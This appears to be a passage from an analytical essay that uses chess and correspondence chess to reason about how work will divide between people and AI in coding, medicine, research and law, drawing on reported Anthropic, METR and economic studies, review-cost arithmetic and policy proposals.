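- The rules stay the same, so a lesson learned last year still holds.
- Machines are far stronger than people.
- A bad move harms nobody outside the game.

| | Chess | Coding | Medicine | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
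| Fixed, agreed goal | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Complete information | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Quick, certain scoring | Yes | For tests, not for upkeep | Rarely | For proofs, seldom otherwise |
| Stable task | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Machine far stronger | Yes | On many tasks | On some tasks | On some tasks |
| Nobody else affected | Yes | No | No | No |
| What chess predicts | – | Machines write code, people direct | Machines take over narrow tasks such as reading scans | Machines take over well-defined problems |

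A fixed goal, unambiguous scoring and stable rules also helped machines become so strong at chess. AlphaZero could play itself as many times as needed, and every game had a definite result. If chess is a guide, machines will surpass people early in other work with these features, and a person's second opinion on each decision will soon stop helping.

A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can practise coding much as AlphaZero practised chess. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and it may take a year to find out that code is hard to maintain. Judging by chess, we should therefore expect machines to take over writing code to a clear specification while people decide what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found roughly this division in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between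 October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, whereas a high chess rating hardly helped centaurs win. The likely reason for the difference is that a chess player never has to explain what the game is for, while someone who wants accounting software has to explain its purpose, which an accountant can probably do in fewer words. More work per instruction doesn't prove that the result was better, though.

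Medicine resembles chess much less. Patients forget to mention symptoms, the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, and two patients with the same disease can reasonably want different things. The machine's lead is also smaller. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of diagnoses, and the AI was more accurate than the doctors in four of them, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Chess therefore predicts little about medicine as a whole. But for a narrow task such as reading a scan, if a later test shows who was right, chess suggests that the doctor's second opinion will lower accuracy more often than it raises it once the machine's lead is large enough.

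The chess results about weaker partners may carry over better to medicine, because they require only that one party starts a job and a less able one continues it. In chess, a sacrifice is a poor choice if the amateur who plays on must find six exact moves to win. Similarly, a treatment that works best with weekly blood tests is a poor recommendation for a clinic that sees its patients every three months.

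In scientific research, choosing the question is part of the job, so the goal isn't fixed. A proof-checking program can verify a proof in minutes, but an experiment may take months, and it can take decades to see whether a result mattered. If research follows the pattern of chess, machines will first take over proofs and problems with a clear measure of success.

People won't necessarily keep the rest of the work just because it lacks some of chess's features. Language models learned to code largely from what people had written, so they didn't need a complete set of rules as AlphaZero did. The table is a better guide to the order in which machines overtake people than to when they do.

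### Correspondence chess as an early warning

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, compares the game to the canary in a coal mine because he expects many professions to be affected in the same way. Correspondence players have databases of earlier games, engines to evaluate moves and complete solutions for endings with up to seven pieces. He argues that most professions have similar tools or soon will, so accountants, doctors, lawyers, artists and taxi drivers will be under stress within a decade.

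Edwards's evidence is what happened to his own ways of winning. When players worked from books, strong ones won by wide margins, as Hans Berliner did when he finished the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Even after engines became good, a hard-working person could find things they missed. In one game, Edwards reached a position for which a well-known opening book gave only one move. Engines also rated that move highly because it kept White a pawn ahead, but it led to an ending that Black could draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won an ending that was too far ahead for the engines to evaluate.

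Then engines began to use neural networks. Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In one game of that final, he tried to win by manoeuvring slowly behind a fixed line of pawns, because he thought engines planned badly in such positions. He needed 37 moves to get his opponent to push a pawn one square. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which chess rules treat as a draw. He tried another plan, but the game was drawn after 119 moves.

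In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards denies that the best hardware simply won, and he still believes that he contributed something. He says his computers checked the new ideas and long manoeuvres, but that these were "human inspired and directed". This is one player's account of his own success, and nobody knows how his computers would have done without him.

There is reason to expect the same in work that shares only some features of chess. Lawyers, for example, also search earlier cases, compare possible arguments and handle some routine matters with known answers. If every firm can cheaply buy tools that do this well, no firm gains an advantage by researching harder. In chess, the advantages claimed for humans also kept shrinking. Kasparov thought in 1998 that the person would supply the long-term plans. By 2023, Edwards's main remaining hope was long-term manoeuvring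 in one kind of position. The advantages that people now claim over machines in law or medicine may last no longer.

But correspondence chess stopped producing winners for a reason that doesn't apply to most professions. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so the contest loses its point as both sides approach perfection. Doctors aren't trying to beat one another, so patients would benefit if every hospital diagnosed almost perfectly. The closest parallels to Edwards's experience are in work that is itself a contest, such as litigation or trading, where a discovery is worth less once the other side's software finds it too.

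The other difference is that chess has a right answer. An episode of the podcast Back in America with Edwards describes his world as one in which "there is a best way to proceed". A lawyer's client may not know whether they want to win the case, settle it quickly or stay on good terms with the other side. A tool can lay out these options, but evaluating them more accurately won't determine what the client wants.

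Edwards therefore seems right about many tasks but too quick to extend his argument to whole professions. His ten-year forecast runs until 2033, so it is too early to check.

### How the useful human contribution moves

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish the parts of a job that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone from the parts that the better of the two does at least as well alone. They call the line between them the "dynamic complementarity boundary". It shifts as machines or people get better, and when someone redesigns how they work together, divides the task differently or changes who has the final say.

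In centaur chess, the human role has shifted from making plans to choosing and managing engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi see this as the human contribution moving to another level instead of disappearing. A person who can no longer improve individual moves might still choose the tools, interpret their output, handle exceptions or set the objective.

They also describe what happens to a person who stays at the old level. Suppose a machine decides correctly with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share h of its mistakes but also spoils a share f of its correct decisions. Accuracy then changes by

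h × (1 − a) − f × a

If a human reviewer corrects half the mistakes of a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises as long as the reviewer spoils less than 5.6 per cent of the machine's correct decisions. That limit falls to about 0.5 per cent if the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, and to 0.05 per cent, or one correct decision in 2,000, if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel".

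The idea of a moving boundary fits the history of chess well, but it was devised after the fact. It would also fit almost any outcome, because whenever people stop being useful at one level, someone can say that their contribution has moved to another. Nothing guarantees that there will always be another level, and chess programs have already started choosing between strategies as well. To make the idea testable, researchers would have to predict which parts of a job people will still help with next year, then measure synergy in each.

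Even in chess, few researchers measure synergy. Of the 84 recent studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated it, and the true number may be lower because their classification doesn't separate synergy from improvement over the person alone. None of the seven was among the 28 studies that included a language model, either alone or in combination with other systems. The chess evidence on synergy therefore comes from engines and similar programs, while the assistants people use at work are language models.

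The map also has a gap in long-term planning, where Edwards thinks people still had something to add. Only 17 of the studies examined it, compared with 63 that examined how players choose a move, and only three of those 17 involved people.

### AI research as a test case

The work of AI companies shows how quickly the division of labour can change. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic puts the figure at under 1 per cent for February, while Reuters gives 1 per cent for March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and did no part of it fully autonomously.

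The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs an outside check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to monitor such figures.

Engineers' work has changed as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code more than they type it.

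Choosing what to try next is one of the higher-level jobs that people might keep. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score on an internal test of this, at difficult points in real research sessions, rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the score is how often Claude picked a better step than the researcher in sessions where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn.

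The test is easier for Claude than it sounds because it leaves out sessions in which the researcher chose well, which a fair comparison would need. It measures how often Claude would have corrected a person's mistake, but not how often it would have spoiled a good decision. Anthropic also cautions that Claude has not yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most.

To examine the overall effect of AI assistance, a small outside team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

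The uncertainty is large. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. The published version also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks most like chess.

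According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the acceleration comes mainly from AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". If that is right, people and AI together currently do better at this work than either would alone, which would be synergy in one of the fields where AI is most capable. Nobody has run the AI-only comparison that would prove this. The synergy may not last long, since Claude's share of the lead rose from about 1 to 26 per cent in half a year.

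AI agents already make too many decisions for people to check them all. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, so software must do nearly all the screening. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A team of people could review that many, so people could still set the goals and deal with the rare exceptions, as Licklider expected in 1960.

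### Automation at work and its effect on jobs

Studies of AI use often separate automation, in which a person hands a whole task to the AI, from augmentation, in which the person and the AI work on it together. "Augmentation" here describes a way of working, not a measured gain in performance, and a person may gain more by handing the task over.

eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that automation made up nearly eight in ten interactions in Anthropic's 2025 data from companies that built Claude into their own software. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three independent research groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This is evidence against the idea that people delegate only trivial tasks.

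These figures cover only one company's products, and they are getting harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) warns that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. An agent can work for hours after one short request, so counting conversations could understate how much work people hand over to AI.

Automating some tasks also doesn't necessarily eliminate the job, but the remaining work can be more or less skilled. Anthropic's Economic Index from January 2026 considered what would remain of various jobs if the tasks people already gave to Claude were removed. Travel agents would no longer plan complicated trips but would still handle ticket purchases and payments. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Both would still work with AI, but the travel agent would have a duller job and probably less bargaining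 power.

Evidence on employment is thin and old. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, from early 2026, found little sign of AI in British or American employment statistics, and job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were rising. But an expert it interviewed pointed out that such statistics lag by some months. The statistics therefore predate most of the change at Anthropic, and they can't show whether people will keep their jobs with the models of late 2026.

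The benefits may also reach people other than the workers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That gain goes to people such as a traveller who plans a trip with a free assistant, rather than to the travel agent who used to plan it.

### Why competition may favour replacement

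A company may remove people from the work even while they still improve it, because they cost money. Ignoring any mistakes the reviewer adds, it pays to keep one if

share of mistakes caught × machine's error rate × cost of a mistake > cost of the review

Suppose a machine drafts contracts and makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of them. A mistake costs £1,000, and a lawyer who catches half of them charges £20 per contract. The review saves 0.5 × 0.05 × £1,000 = £25 per contract on average, so it is worth paying for. If a better machine makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of contracts, the review saves £5 and the company will drop it, although the lawyer still catches half the mistakes. The review would remain worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than £4,000.

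The company may drop the lawyer even earlier if its customers bear the cost of mistakes. Catching mistakes then saves the company nothing, while a rival without a lawyer can charge £20 less. Customers who can't judge the quality of a contract will tend to pick the cheaper one. Competition pushes companies towards the arrangement that is cheapest for them, which may not be the best overall because bad decisions outside chess can harm other people.

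Partnership can also speed up replacement by producing training data. For example, the customer-service assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had learned from the best agents. Any correction an expert makes to an AI's draft could be used to train the next version.

### Goals and responsibility

One reply is that people will still have to decide what the work is for. Measures of synergy leave out this contribution, because researchers can score a team only after someone has chosen the goal. For example, however accurate diagnosis becomes, the choice between a shorter life at home and a longer one in hospital will still depend on what the patient prefers.

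This is a good reason to expect people to keep a role, but perhaps a small one. A patient can state a preference in a few minutes, and the hospital doesn't need a large staff to hear it. Machines are also getting better at working out what people want. Someone who approves a machine's proposed goals is still formally in charge, but may have little influence if they always accept the first suggestion.

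Another reply is that someone has to be responsible for the result. Law and custom can keep a doctor or an engineer in the process when their judgement no longer improves it, and making companies pay for mistakes would reduce their incentive to cut corners. But someone who signs off 480 decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, so they would take the blame for decisions they couldn't really check. A patient might be safer if the hospital spent the money for this review on testing the system instead.

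### Choosing which machines to build

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that the outcome depends partly on what people decide to build. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they favour tools that create new tasks or extend what workers can do, such as one that could help an electrician or a nurse solve a problem that would otherwise need a specialist. They think companies underinvest in such tools, and suggest that governments tax labour and equipment more equally, fund research on technology that complements people, and build their own expertise in AI. Brynjolfsson, arguing against AI that imitates people, reaches a similar view of taxes.

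Policy of this kind can make other uses of people's time more attractive, but it can't make a person's second opinion useful once that opinion mostly spoils correct decisions. It may work best where chess is a poor model. A home-care nurse, for example, deals with incomplete information, changing needs and a patient who has to agree to the plan. A tool could help with much of this work, but there is no single best move it could choose in the nurse's place. Governments would have to predict which tools will complement people and for how long, which is difficult. A guide that lets a nurse do a specialist's work might let an untrained person do the nurse's work a few years later.

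### Playing without the machine

Chess is more popular than ever, decades after machines surpassed the world champion, and people often take comfort in this. But ordinary tournaments ban engines during the game. Players use them at home to prepare and to study their mistakes, then compete without them. Chess played in partnership with engines has struggled, as the shortage of entrants for the correspondence world championship shows.

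Chess shows that an activity can survive when people value the human effort in it and agree to keep machines out. Some paid work is like that, such as live music and sport, but in most work the customer wants the result and doesn't mind how it came about. Most chess players also never earned money from the game, so its popularity gives someone who reads scans for a living little reason to expect their job to last.
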